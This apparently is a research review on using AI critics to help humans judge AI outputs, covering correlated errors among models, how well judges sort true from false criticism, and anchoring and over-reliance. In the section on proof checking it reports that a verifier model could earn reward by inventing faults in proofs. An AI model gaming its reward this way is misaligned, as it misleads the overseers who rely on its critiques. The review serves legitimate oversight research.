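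One AI reviewer made 26.9% of the points that a human reviewer had made, and three AI reviewers together made 46.3%. Three independent reviewers with the same individual rate would have made 61%. The three AI reviewers commented on the same parts of the paper as the humans in 83.0% of cases, but often had a different complaint. Longer lists of comments might have matched more of the human reviewers' points.

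Scores show a similar pattern. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI reviewers score 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

Noisy human scores could explain some of that low correlation, but probably not all of it. Suppose a human score at ICLR is as reliable as the journal average of 0.34. If people and AI models were measuring the same thing and differed only in their noise, their scores would correlate at about √(0.49 × 0.34), or 0.41. The actual correlation is much lower, which suggests that AI reviewers agree with each other partly because they respond to something human reviewers don't. This doesn't show which group is closer to the truth, because human reviewers share biases too.

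Acceptance decisions may not settle that question, but human scores matched them more closely than AI scores did. Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 papers that had received both human reviews and reviews that detection software classified as AI-written. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time, where chance is 50%.

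This comparison is partly circular because the conference used the human scores to decide which papers to accept. It also used the AI-written reviews, which reviewers had submitted in the normal way, but human reviews were nearly four times as common across the conference, so the result can't establish that human scores are closer to a paper's true quality.

The AI reviewers also repeated phrases across papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. Such questions can be useful, but a critic that asks them about every paper is not responding to the particular work. Baumann and colleagues used one fixed prompt, so more varied instructions might have produced more varied criticism.

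### What agreement between AI models is worth

Studies in which several AI models answer questions or vote on outputs can measure shared errors more directly, because the researchers know or can estimate the right answers. But the models in these studies don't write criticisms, so the results apply to critics only to the extent that performance on both tasks depends on what a model fails to notice.

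Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The expected rate would be 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

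Shared errors affect a single critic as well as a group. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A critic may likewise miss an error that it would have made itself.

Researchers often express shared errors as an *effective number* of independent judges:

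effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The denominator has the same form as in the Spearman–Brown formula, where a high correlation is a good sign if it comes from quality. A high *r* is always bad because it comes from shared mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.39).

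All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one model disagreed.

Ambiguous sentences probably aren't the main explanation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, however, and the models may have agreed on a defensible reading that most people rejected.

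Newer and more accurate models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If some of the benchmark's answers are wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong on those items, which would exaggerate the correlation.

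These results support the shared-bias model's prediction that **when similar critics agree, they are less likely to be right than their agreement suggests**. This is an inference, because none of these experiments gave a human judge several AI critiques and measured how much the judge trusted a repeated criticism. If it is correct, a judge should give an objection made by three copies of one model little more weight than the same objection made by one copy. The judge also can't treat silence from all three as three separate assurances that the output is sound.

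### Why a different critic helps more than another copy

In the shared-bias model, adding a different kind of critic can help more than adding another of the same kind. Suppose a second kind is exactly as accurate as the first but has its own, unrelated bias. Averaging the two kinds then reduces the bias as well as the noise. One critic of each kind gives a correlation with true quality of 0.71, the same as three of one kind. Two of each kind do slightly better than ten of one kind, and the ceiling rises from 0.82 to 0.89.

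The second forecast is therefore that **a different kind of critic will add more than another copy of the first**, but it is hard to know which critics are really different.

Choosing models from different companies isn't enough to make their errors independent. The three pairs of models whose errors were most alike in Kohli's study all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models, using one to check the evidence that others had proposed. Replacing the checker with a model from another family didn't make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single model's verdicts.

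Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the forecast more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that were probably generated by Claude Opus 4.6. Two new sessions of the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. One such session and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, though two independent reviewers with the same individual success rates would have found 64%.

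This fits the forecast, but it is weak evidence. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was different. Song could not check the same-model records against raw outputs, and excluded one run of doubtful origin from another condition. The three same-model runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best one. Most of the reviews in that run were in English, but the software counted detections by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean, so it may have missed some valid detections.

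Critics that differ in ability can also be more independent, but adding weaker ones can limit the panel's accuracy. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones. The small models made different mistakes from the leading models, but many more of them. Adding them doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, which was better than the six leading models (90.0%) but worse than GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone (93.3%).

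Weak critics may do less harm when they write criticisms than when they vote, because a judge can check a criticism and reject it, while a bad vote counts as much as a good one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, the commercial tool Refine.ink found only 57 errors on its own, but adding it to the best model produced more new detections than adding any other system. Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for the best model.

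The clearest gains come from critics that work in a different way. Dong compared an AI auditor with software that applies fixed rules on 140 faulty data items. The software flagged 92 and the auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the roughly 114 expected if they had found faults independently. None of the groups of AI models described above came this close to independence.

A second test showed why the two methods complement each other. The software checked whether the numbers in a report matched the results file and the log of the run that produced them. It flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three places. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, although on a later reading only 21 of its objections correctly identified the fault. A developer who already has one AI critic may therefore gain more from a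 simple program that checks sums and sources than from a second AI critic, at least where such checks are possible.

People are another kind of critic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 5.1% of the pairs of criticisms from an AI and a human reviewer matched, compared with 3% for two humans and 21% for two AI reviewers. One AI reviewer therefore adds nearly as much variety to a human panel as another person would, but a second AI reviewer probably adds less. The judge is also a person, and can find flaws that every AI critic misses, but only by looking for flaws in the output as well as checking the ones the critics listed.

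## Whether human judges can tell good criticism from bad

However many critics a developer uses, a person still has to decide which criticisms to believe. Correct criticisms improve the verdict only if the judge accepts them, and accepting false ones makes it worse, so the judge's ability to tell them apart limits how much even an excellent critic can help.

### One critic, two judges

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, and 20 of them contain a serious flaw. A critic objects to 32 outputs, making one criticism of each. It is right about 16 of them, so its detection rate is 80% and its precision is 50%. Two judges rely entirely on the critic to find flaws. Clara accepts every criticism, while David checks each one and always recognises the false ones.

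| | Flawed outputs approved | Sound outputs rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything unread | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| A judge with no critic who finds 30% of flaws | 14 | 0 | 86 |
| Clara | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| David | 4 | 0 | 96 |

Clara does no better than someone who approves everything unread, and does worse than the judge with no critic. Being more sceptical would not help. If she accepted half of the criticisms at random, 8 would be correct and 8 false, and the total would still be 80.

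Compared with approving everything, the gain in correct verdicts is

*N* × (*Pa* − (1 − *P*)*b*)

Here *N* is the number of outputs the critic objects to, *P* is its precision, *a* is the share of correct criticisms the judge accepts, and *b* is the share of false ones the judge accepts. The gain is positive only if *a* ÷ *b* is greater than (1 − *P*) ÷ *P*. At a precision of 50%, the judge only has to accept correct criticisms more often than false ones. At 12%, which a critic might have when it reviews a strong model that makes few mistakes, the judge has to accept correct criticisms more than seven times as often as false ones.

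Clara's verdicts could still be useful if approving a flawed output does far more harm than rejecting a sound one, since Clara approves no more flawed outputs than David does. But if the developer trains the model on these verdicts, half of Clara's rejections will discourage good work.

### Judging a whole review

A judge who can't check a criticism may go by how thorough it looks. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this with 458 people who had reviewed papers, or overseen reviewers, at the NeurIPS 2022 conference. They took one review of each of ten papers and made a longer copy with no new content. To do this, they turned the review form's headings into introductory sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the multiple-choice answers in words, and pasted in text from the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268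 words to 755. Each participant received one paper and, at random, either its original review or the padded copy.

On a seven-point scale, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. In a random pair of ratings, one for each version of the same review, the padded version scores higher 64% of the time, with ties counted as half. Padding raised coverage scores the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, even though the longer reviews covered nothing extra.

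The participants were experienced reviewers with the paper in front of them, and they still rated padded reviews higher. An AI critic trained on ratings like these would probably learn to pad, and extra text costs almost nothing to generate. The trial does not show that padding makes people accept false criticisms, because participants rated whole reviews and their ratings had no consequences.

Goldberg and colleagues also collected 24,638 ratings of 9,870 ordinary reviews. Leaving out ties, two people who had rated the same two reviews disagreed 28% to 32% of the time about which was better, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings. Reviewers at an earlier NeurIPS disagreed at a similar rate when comparing papers.

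The same data yield estimates of how much ratings vary between reviews, between raters, and for no identifiable reason. These estimates give a single rating an ICC of about 0.34 for raters who were not the paper's authors. Bornmann and colleagues found the same average for reviewers of journal manuscripts, so judging a review seems to be about as hard as judging a paper. Ratings do reflect the quality of reviews to some extent. In an earlier medical study that Goldberg and colleagues cite, editors rated reviews somewhat higher when the reviewers had reported more of the planted flaws.

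Authors were also biased against reviews that recommended rejecting their paper, rating them 1.4 points lower than reviews of similar length and quality that recommended accepting it. A developer's staff might be similarly biased against criticisms of their model.

### Judging one criticism at a time

Judges might do better when deciding whether one particular claim is true than when rating a whole review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* provides some evidence for this. Two scientists independently rated each of 908 criticisms of 27 papers, with no training session beforehand to agree on standards.

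| Question | Criticisms with two ratings | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Kappa, human-written only | Kappa, AI-written only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct and clearly stated? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| How significant is it (three levels)? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Does it come with enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Two experts usually agree on whether a criticism is correct, but agree much less often on whether it matters. The 85.8% agreement on correctness is partly explained by the fact that most of the criticisms were correct, which also lowers kappa. If both experts rejected criticisms at the same rate, the figures imply that each called about 89% of them correct. Someone who called every criticism correct without reading it would then have agreed with an expert about 89% of the time, more often than a second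 expert did. When one expert called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

The experts agreed more often about which AI-written criticisms were incorrect. By the same calculation, when one expert called an AI criticism incorrect, the other agreed about 54% of the time. Kappa for these criticisms was 0.47 on correctness but only 0.22 on significance, so the experts agreed more about which were wrong than about which were important.

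The order was reversed for human-written criticisms. One possible reason is that the AI reviewers had to quote the sentence or code they objected to, which gave the expert something specific to check. AI criticisms were also wrong slightly more often, which by itself tends to raise kappa.

We can use these figures to estimate how a real judge might compare with Clara and David. If we take one expert's ratings as the truth, the other expert accepted about 93% of the correct AI criticisms and 46% of the false ones. A judge with those rates would accept roughly 15 of the 16 correct criticisms in the example and 7 of the 16 false ones. This judge would reach 88 correct verdicts out of 100, barely more than the 86 from the judge with no critic.

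This estimate is pessimistic in that it counts every disagreement as the second expert's error. Experts were also told to mark a criticism as incorrect if they had the slightest doubt, so some disagreements may only reflect how strict each expert was. But these specialists spent about three hours on each paper, and many judges will have less knowledge and much less time.

An AI model could sort the criticisms instead. Claude Opus 4.7's ratings matched the experts' 87.9% of the time for correctness, 56.7% for significance and 85.6% for evidence, about as often as the experts' ratings matched each other. But a rater who marked every criticism correct would again score slightly higher than 87.9%, so that figure does not show that the model can pick out false criticisms.

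### Is a criticism of a criticism easier to judge?

Critique-assisted evaluation depends on the assumption that judging a criticism is easier than judging the whole output. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose that judging a criticism of a criticism is easier still, and so on for each further level. They compare this to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments without reviewing every detail. If they are right, people could supervise a model whose work they don't understand by having AI models criticise one another for several rounds and judging only the last round.

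The experiment involved 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. In the first stage, participants answered a question and explained their reasoning. In the second, a participant read two other people's answers, wrote a critique comparing them, and chose an answer. In the third, a participant also read two of these critiques before choosing. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage.

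People who read more of other people's work might do better simply because more effort has gone into the question. The researchers therefore also took majority votes among answers or critiques that required about the same total effort as one critique of critiques. The last column shows whichever vote did better:

| Questions | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote for equal effort |
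|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Reasoning about figures | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, but voting accounts for most of the gain. The participants' largest advantage over the best vote was four percentage points, fewer than three questions out of 64, and they had no advantage in Chinese reading. They did more than count opinions, though, since they beat a simple vote among the answers and critiques they had read by three to nine points. Adding another level raised accuracy to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, 3.9 and 2.6 points above the best vote that took equal effort.

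The results were less encouraging when AI models wrote the answers and critiques. The same participants took harder questions with help from two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model that newer ones have long since overtaken:

| Questions and model | Person alone | Reading AI answers | Also reading AI critiques | Also reading AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
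| Mathematics, large model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, large model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The last level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. In English, people's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 67.2% with the large model's answers, but the model alone scored 65.6%, so they could have done nearly as well by copying it. The later changes amount to between one and five questions each, and some could easily be chance.

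The experiments support the claim that people answer multiple-choice questions better after reading other people's reasoning and criticisms. They don't establish that judging gets easier at each level. At every stage, participants answered the original question, and nobody asked them whether a particular criticism was correct or important, so a person could get the right answer while believing a false criticism.

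Mathematical proofs provide better evidence that checking a criticism is easier than producing one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier model to list the faults in a proof and score it. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score.

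With the second model's feedback, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate. Shao and colleagues conclude that checking reported faults is easier than finding them, and that models need fewer examples to learn to check. However, the quality ratings came from the second model, which had helped to produce the improvement. The result also covers only an AI judge and proofs, where a reported fault usually concerns a specific step.

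### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A test that scores only verdicts would not detect the faults the verifier invented. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia et al.) includes errors marked by experts, which researchers can use to distinguish a critic that points out real flaws from one that persuades the judge to reject bad work for false reasons.

One part of *FindTheFlaws* comes close to directly testing whether people can judge criticism. Programmers read an argument about whether a piece of code was correct, then decided whether the argument reached the right conclusion. If the argument was bad, they also had to explain what was wrong with it.

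| Task | Experts | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the argument's conclusion is right (F1) | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Explaining what is wrong with a bad argument | 60% | 77% |
| The same, when the argument reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reasons | 26% | 40% |

The last row matters most for a developer who wants to fix the code. A judge who accepts such an argument correctly rejects the program, but the developer then rewrites the wrong line and still has the bug.

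The experts also had an F1 score of 0.98 when they judged the code directly, compared with 0.89 when they judged arguments about it. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different mixes of right and wrong items, which affects F1. Still, it does not support the idea that a criticism is always easier to judge than the work it criticises.

The low figures for explaining errors may understate what the experts could do. An AI model judged whether each explanation matched a single expert's account of the error. Experts often disagreed about what was wrong, so some explanations that didn't match may have been reasonable.

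### Which criticisms a judge can check

Some criticisms are easier for a judge to check than others, which helps explain the mixed results. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *witness* for something that proves an answer wrong and that a person can verify by checking a small part of the answer, such as an input that makes a program fail, a counterexample to a mathematical claim, or an algebra mistake in one step. A judge who can't confirm that a 50-page proof is valid may still be able to confirm that one step doesn't follow from the step before. The paper notes that subjective judgments usually offer no witness.

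*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation helps a person decide only as far as it lets them verify the answer. For example, if an AI says that a maze has a way out, the person would have to solve the maze to check, but if the AI also draws the route, they can check by following it.

Fok and Weld listed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, no such gain could be credited to the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the studies' results were already known, which may have made the pattern look cleaner than it is.

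Jain and colleagues tested something similar in fact-checking experiments. On 280 sentences the AI was unsure about, showing people only its search results and the quotations it selected raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict, which people did not see, was right, and did not fall when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict removed this advantage, because they then relied on the AI too much when it was wrong.

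However, the quotations no longer made a significant difference in a later round, when the participants had more practice and did better without help. Checkable evidence may therefore help inexperienced judges most.

Together, these findings support a forecast: **critics will help judges most where the judge can check a criticism by running code, reading a cited line or redoing a calculation, and least where it depends on importance.** This is an inference, since none of these studies compared judges' ability to sort true from false criticisms across such categories. The forecast implies an order roughly like this:

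| Criticism | How a judge can check it | Expected help |
|---|---|---|
| "The program crashes on an empty list" | Run it on an empty list | High |
| "The source gives a different date" | Read the cited line | High |
| "The percentages add up to 104" | Add them | High |
| "The report never mentions side effects" | Search the whole report | Medium |
| "The sample is too small for this field" | Know what the field accepts | Low without expertise |
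| "This weakness undermines the conclusion" | Weigh it against everything else | Low |

Claims that something is missing fall in the middle because they are easier to refute than to confirm. If a criticism says that a text omits side effects, a judge can refute it by finding one sentence about them, but has to read the whole text to confirm it.

The forecast also depends on whether the judge has the means to check. Code is usually easy to test, but the contractors could not run the code in the CriticGPT experiment where the critic did not improve verdicts. This may have contributed to the lack of improvement, although McAleese and colleagues suggest a different explanation.

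The most common complaint about the AI critics in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* was that they ignored a field's norms. This kind of mistake is hard for judges to detect. A judge who checks the facts in such a criticism will often find them correct, and may then also accept an exaggerated view of their importance.

Researchers could test the forecast by giving judges a mixture of true and false criticisms of each kind and measuring how often they accept the true ones and the false ones. The researchers could easily establish whether a criticism about a crash or a wrong date is true, but for criticisms about importance they would have to rely on experts, who gave the same rating only about 60% of the time.

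## Anchoring and over-reliance when the critique is seen first

Experts who rate criticisms one at a time can reject many of the false ones. But in ordinary use, a judge has to score the output, often with the critique already on the screen. The critique may then shape the judge's opinion of the output before the judge has checked the critique for accuracy.

### Four reasons a score can change

Suppose a judge is scoring AI-written reports from 1 to 10 and notices a 3 left on the form from a different report. Anchoring occurs if the judge then gives the current report a lower score than they otherwise would have, even though they know the 3 is irrelevant.

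*Herding* means doing what others do instead of acting on one's own information. For example, the judge thinks the report is good, sees that two colleagues gave it a 4, and also gives it a 4 without asking why.

Suppose a critic points out that the report counts some patients twice. The judge checks, finds that the critic is right, and lowers the score. This is justified updating, which is the purpose of having a critic.

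*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice from a machine. For example, a critic claims that a quotation does not appear in the source, and the judge lowers the score without opening the source, even though the quotation is on its second page. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

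In all four cases, an observer would see only that the score fell after the judge read something.

### Measuring the weight of advice

Researchers often measure influence by how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final score − initial score) ÷ (advised score − initial score)

If a judge first scores a report 4, reads a critique that recommends 8, and settles on 5, the weight is (5 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it completely.

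Whether 0.25 is too high or too low depends on the report. If it deserves an 8, the judge moved too little. If it deserves a 4, the judge should not have moved at all. An average over many reports has the same problem. Suppose three judges each start at 4 on two reports and receive the advice "8" both times, but only the first report deserves it:

| Judge | Final score for the report that deserves 8 | Final score for the report that deserves 4 | Average weight | Average error |
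|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Felix | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Grace | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |

All three have the same average weight, although Emma is always right and Grace is always wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. To measure that, researchers need to know which advice was correct.

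A weight of zero is not the ideal either. If the judge and the critic make unrelated errors and neither is biased, the most accurate combination gives the critic a weight of

variance of the judge's errors ÷ (variance of the judge's errors + variance of the critic's errors)

A critic as accurate as the judge should get a weight of 0.5, and one with a third of the judge's error variance should get 0.75.

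The formula also requires an initial score, which a judge who reads the critique first never gives. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a final score matching the critic's doesn't prove influence, because the judge might have reached it alone. To measure influence without an initial score, researchers have to compare judges who saw the critique with similar judges who did not.

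### Do reviewers cling to their first score?

Few reviewers change their scores after authors reply to the reviews. At NeurIPS 2016, scores changed in only 9.8% of reviews. Reviewers may be anchored to their first score, or the replies may be unconvincing.

To separate these explanations, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) had 108 computer science researchers review an invented paper. The invented paper's main result was an animated graph in which a rating rose from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. Half the participants saw the graph stuck on its first frame, where the rating reached only 2.23. After they submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page, and invited them to revise their scores. The control group saw the working graph from the start.

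| Average score | First score, broken graph | Revised score | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the conclusions (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

After reviewers revised their scores, their average overall score had moved about 75% of the way to the control group's, and their average score for evidence ended slightly above it. Neither remaining difference was statistically significant. Anchoring would have kept the revised scores below the control group's.

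However, the overall score is weak evidence against anchoring. If we pick one reviewer at random from each group, the chance that the control reviewer gave the higher overall score is 50%, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval 40% to 61%). That interval includes 59%, which is what the chance would have been if nobody had revised their score. The evidence score is more informative because its interval excludes the result we would see if nobody had revised.

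Liu and colleagues tested whether reviewers anchor on their own first score, not on someone else's critique. The trial still matters for AI evaluation because one way to protect judges from a critic's influence is to have them score first, which would work poorly if they then refused to change their minds. These reviewers changed their minds when the new evidence was clear and nobody was to blame for the error, though a disputed criticism might have moved them less.

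### Do reviewers follow each other?

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, looked for herding at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. They selected 1,544 seemingly borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for about half of the papers, chosen at random, and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the rest.

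Papers with a favourable first speaker were accepted slightly less often than the others (21% compared with 25%), though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). If reviewers followed the first speaker, these papers should have been accepted more often. The average score rose by 0.01 points in both groups.

Not every reviewer did as asked, but the openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in one group and 2.76 in the other, on a six-point scale. The confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from 8 percentage points lower with a favourable opener to 1 point higher, so a large herding effect is unlikely.

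Reviewers' scores did move closer together, with the standard deviation of a paper's scores falling by about a fifth regardless of who spoke first. But everyone had submitted a review before the discussion and could read the other reviews, so they may have learned little new from the opening comment. The trial does not show what happens when people read another opinion before forming their own.

### What happens when reviewers see other scores?

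In *Social Influence among Experts*, first released in 2019 as *Do experts listen to other experts?*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues describe an experiment with 277 medical school faculty members who reviewed 47 research proposals. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented the range and set it entirely above or below the reviewer's own score. A control group saw only their own scores again. Everyone could then revise their scores.

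Reviewers changed their score in 47% of the reviews where they saw other scores, and in none of the 30 control reviews. All but one of the changes went towards the other scores, and 87% were by a single point. It made no difference whether the scores supposedly came from the reviewer's own discipline or another one.

The invented scores contained no information about the proposals, but the reviewers didn't know this. If they believed that several experts disagreed with them, they had good reason to revise their scores. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, Teplitskiy said that it was generally good to consider other opinions, especially those of serious experts. Under the researchers' model, nearly all reviewers should have revised their scores at least a little, so the reviewers may have given other opinions too little weight. The experiment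 shows that the invented scores influenced reviewers, but it can't show that the reviewers reasoned badly.

Small changes in scores can still matter when few proposals win. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that only two of six winners would still have won if the revised scores had counted. This result probably exaggerates the effect of real disagreement, because reviewers who gave the top score always saw lower scores from the others.

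Reviewers lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24% of the time. If judges of AI outputs behave the same way, they may seldom correct a very low first score caused by a false criticism. This is speculative, because reviewers chose their own first scores, and those who gave very low ones may have had better reasons than those who gave very high ones.

Female reviewers changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than male reviewers, and the most highly cited reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than the rest. A critic could therefore affect some judges' verdicts much more than others', even if every judge sees the same criticisms.

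### Limited AI help at ICML 2026

In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim and colleagues report on a much larger trial, which tested two policies on AI use at ICML 2026. The conservative policy banned reviewers from using language models. The permissive policy let them use models to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to assess the paper or suggest points for the review.

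Of 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the conservative one. The results were almost identical:

| | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |

Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. The organisers also randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to a policy and compared reviews of the same papers. Those written under the permissive policy were about 5.5% longer, but the scores again barely differed.

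The trial does not show whether AI critiques anchor reviewers. Both policies forbade reviewers from asking a model for a critique, so the trial did not compare people who had seen one with people who had not. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the conservative policy said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

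The policies affected behaviour, but not by much. In a sample of reviews by the randomly assigned reviewers, detection software classified 48% as human-written under the conservative policy and 35% under the permissive one. If the extra 13% of reviewers who used AI under the permissive policy had all read an AI critique that raised their scores by half a point, the average score would have risen by only 0.06, which is within the trial's margin of error. If critiques raised some scores and lowered others, the average might not have changed at all.

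### Which kinds of AI help mislead fact-checkers?

The Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues provides more direct evidence because the researchers controlled what each person saw. They compared ten groups of about 72 participants each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work, such as its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict or stated confidence. The comparison below covers the 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence, where its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

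| What participants saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | Lower accuracy, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
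| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Participants relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its confidence or its reasoning, even though the instructions warned them several times that the AI could be wrong. The explanation seems to have made the verdict more persuasive, though it might have been expected to help people spot a bad one.

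The same displays helped most when the AI was right. Showing evidence, reasoning and a verdict together raised accuracy on those sentences from about 71% to 86%. The AI was right on 60% of the sentences, so a drop of about 22 points on the other 40% would cancel this gain. These displays did not significantly improve overall accuracy, so the actual drop was probably not far below 22 points.

Showing the verdict alone may not be safe. It lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of showing the verdict with confidence narrowly reached significance, so the study does not establish a real difference between the two displays.

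Showing participants two opposing arguments did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help them either. Jain and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored the arguments. Only quoted evidence helped without causing over-reliance.

Experience did not protect people from the more persuasive display. By a later round, the average accuracy of unaided participants across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. People who are better at a task can lose more accuracy by following a weak adviser, and on the sentences the AI was unsure about, those who saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence did significantly worse than those with no help.

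### Newer trials with right and wrong advice

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) comes closest to testing judges with both good and bad AI critiques. Twelve experts scored twelve teaching videos on ten criteria without help. They then saw scores and explanations from a system built on Gemini 3 Flash, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away from the originals. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were deliberate.

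The experts disagreed with the AI on 44% of the planted errors and on 10% of its correct scores. They rejected 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. Their verdicts changed less than their stated opinions of the AI. They revised 17% of their scores after seeing correct AI scores and 21% after seeing planted errors.

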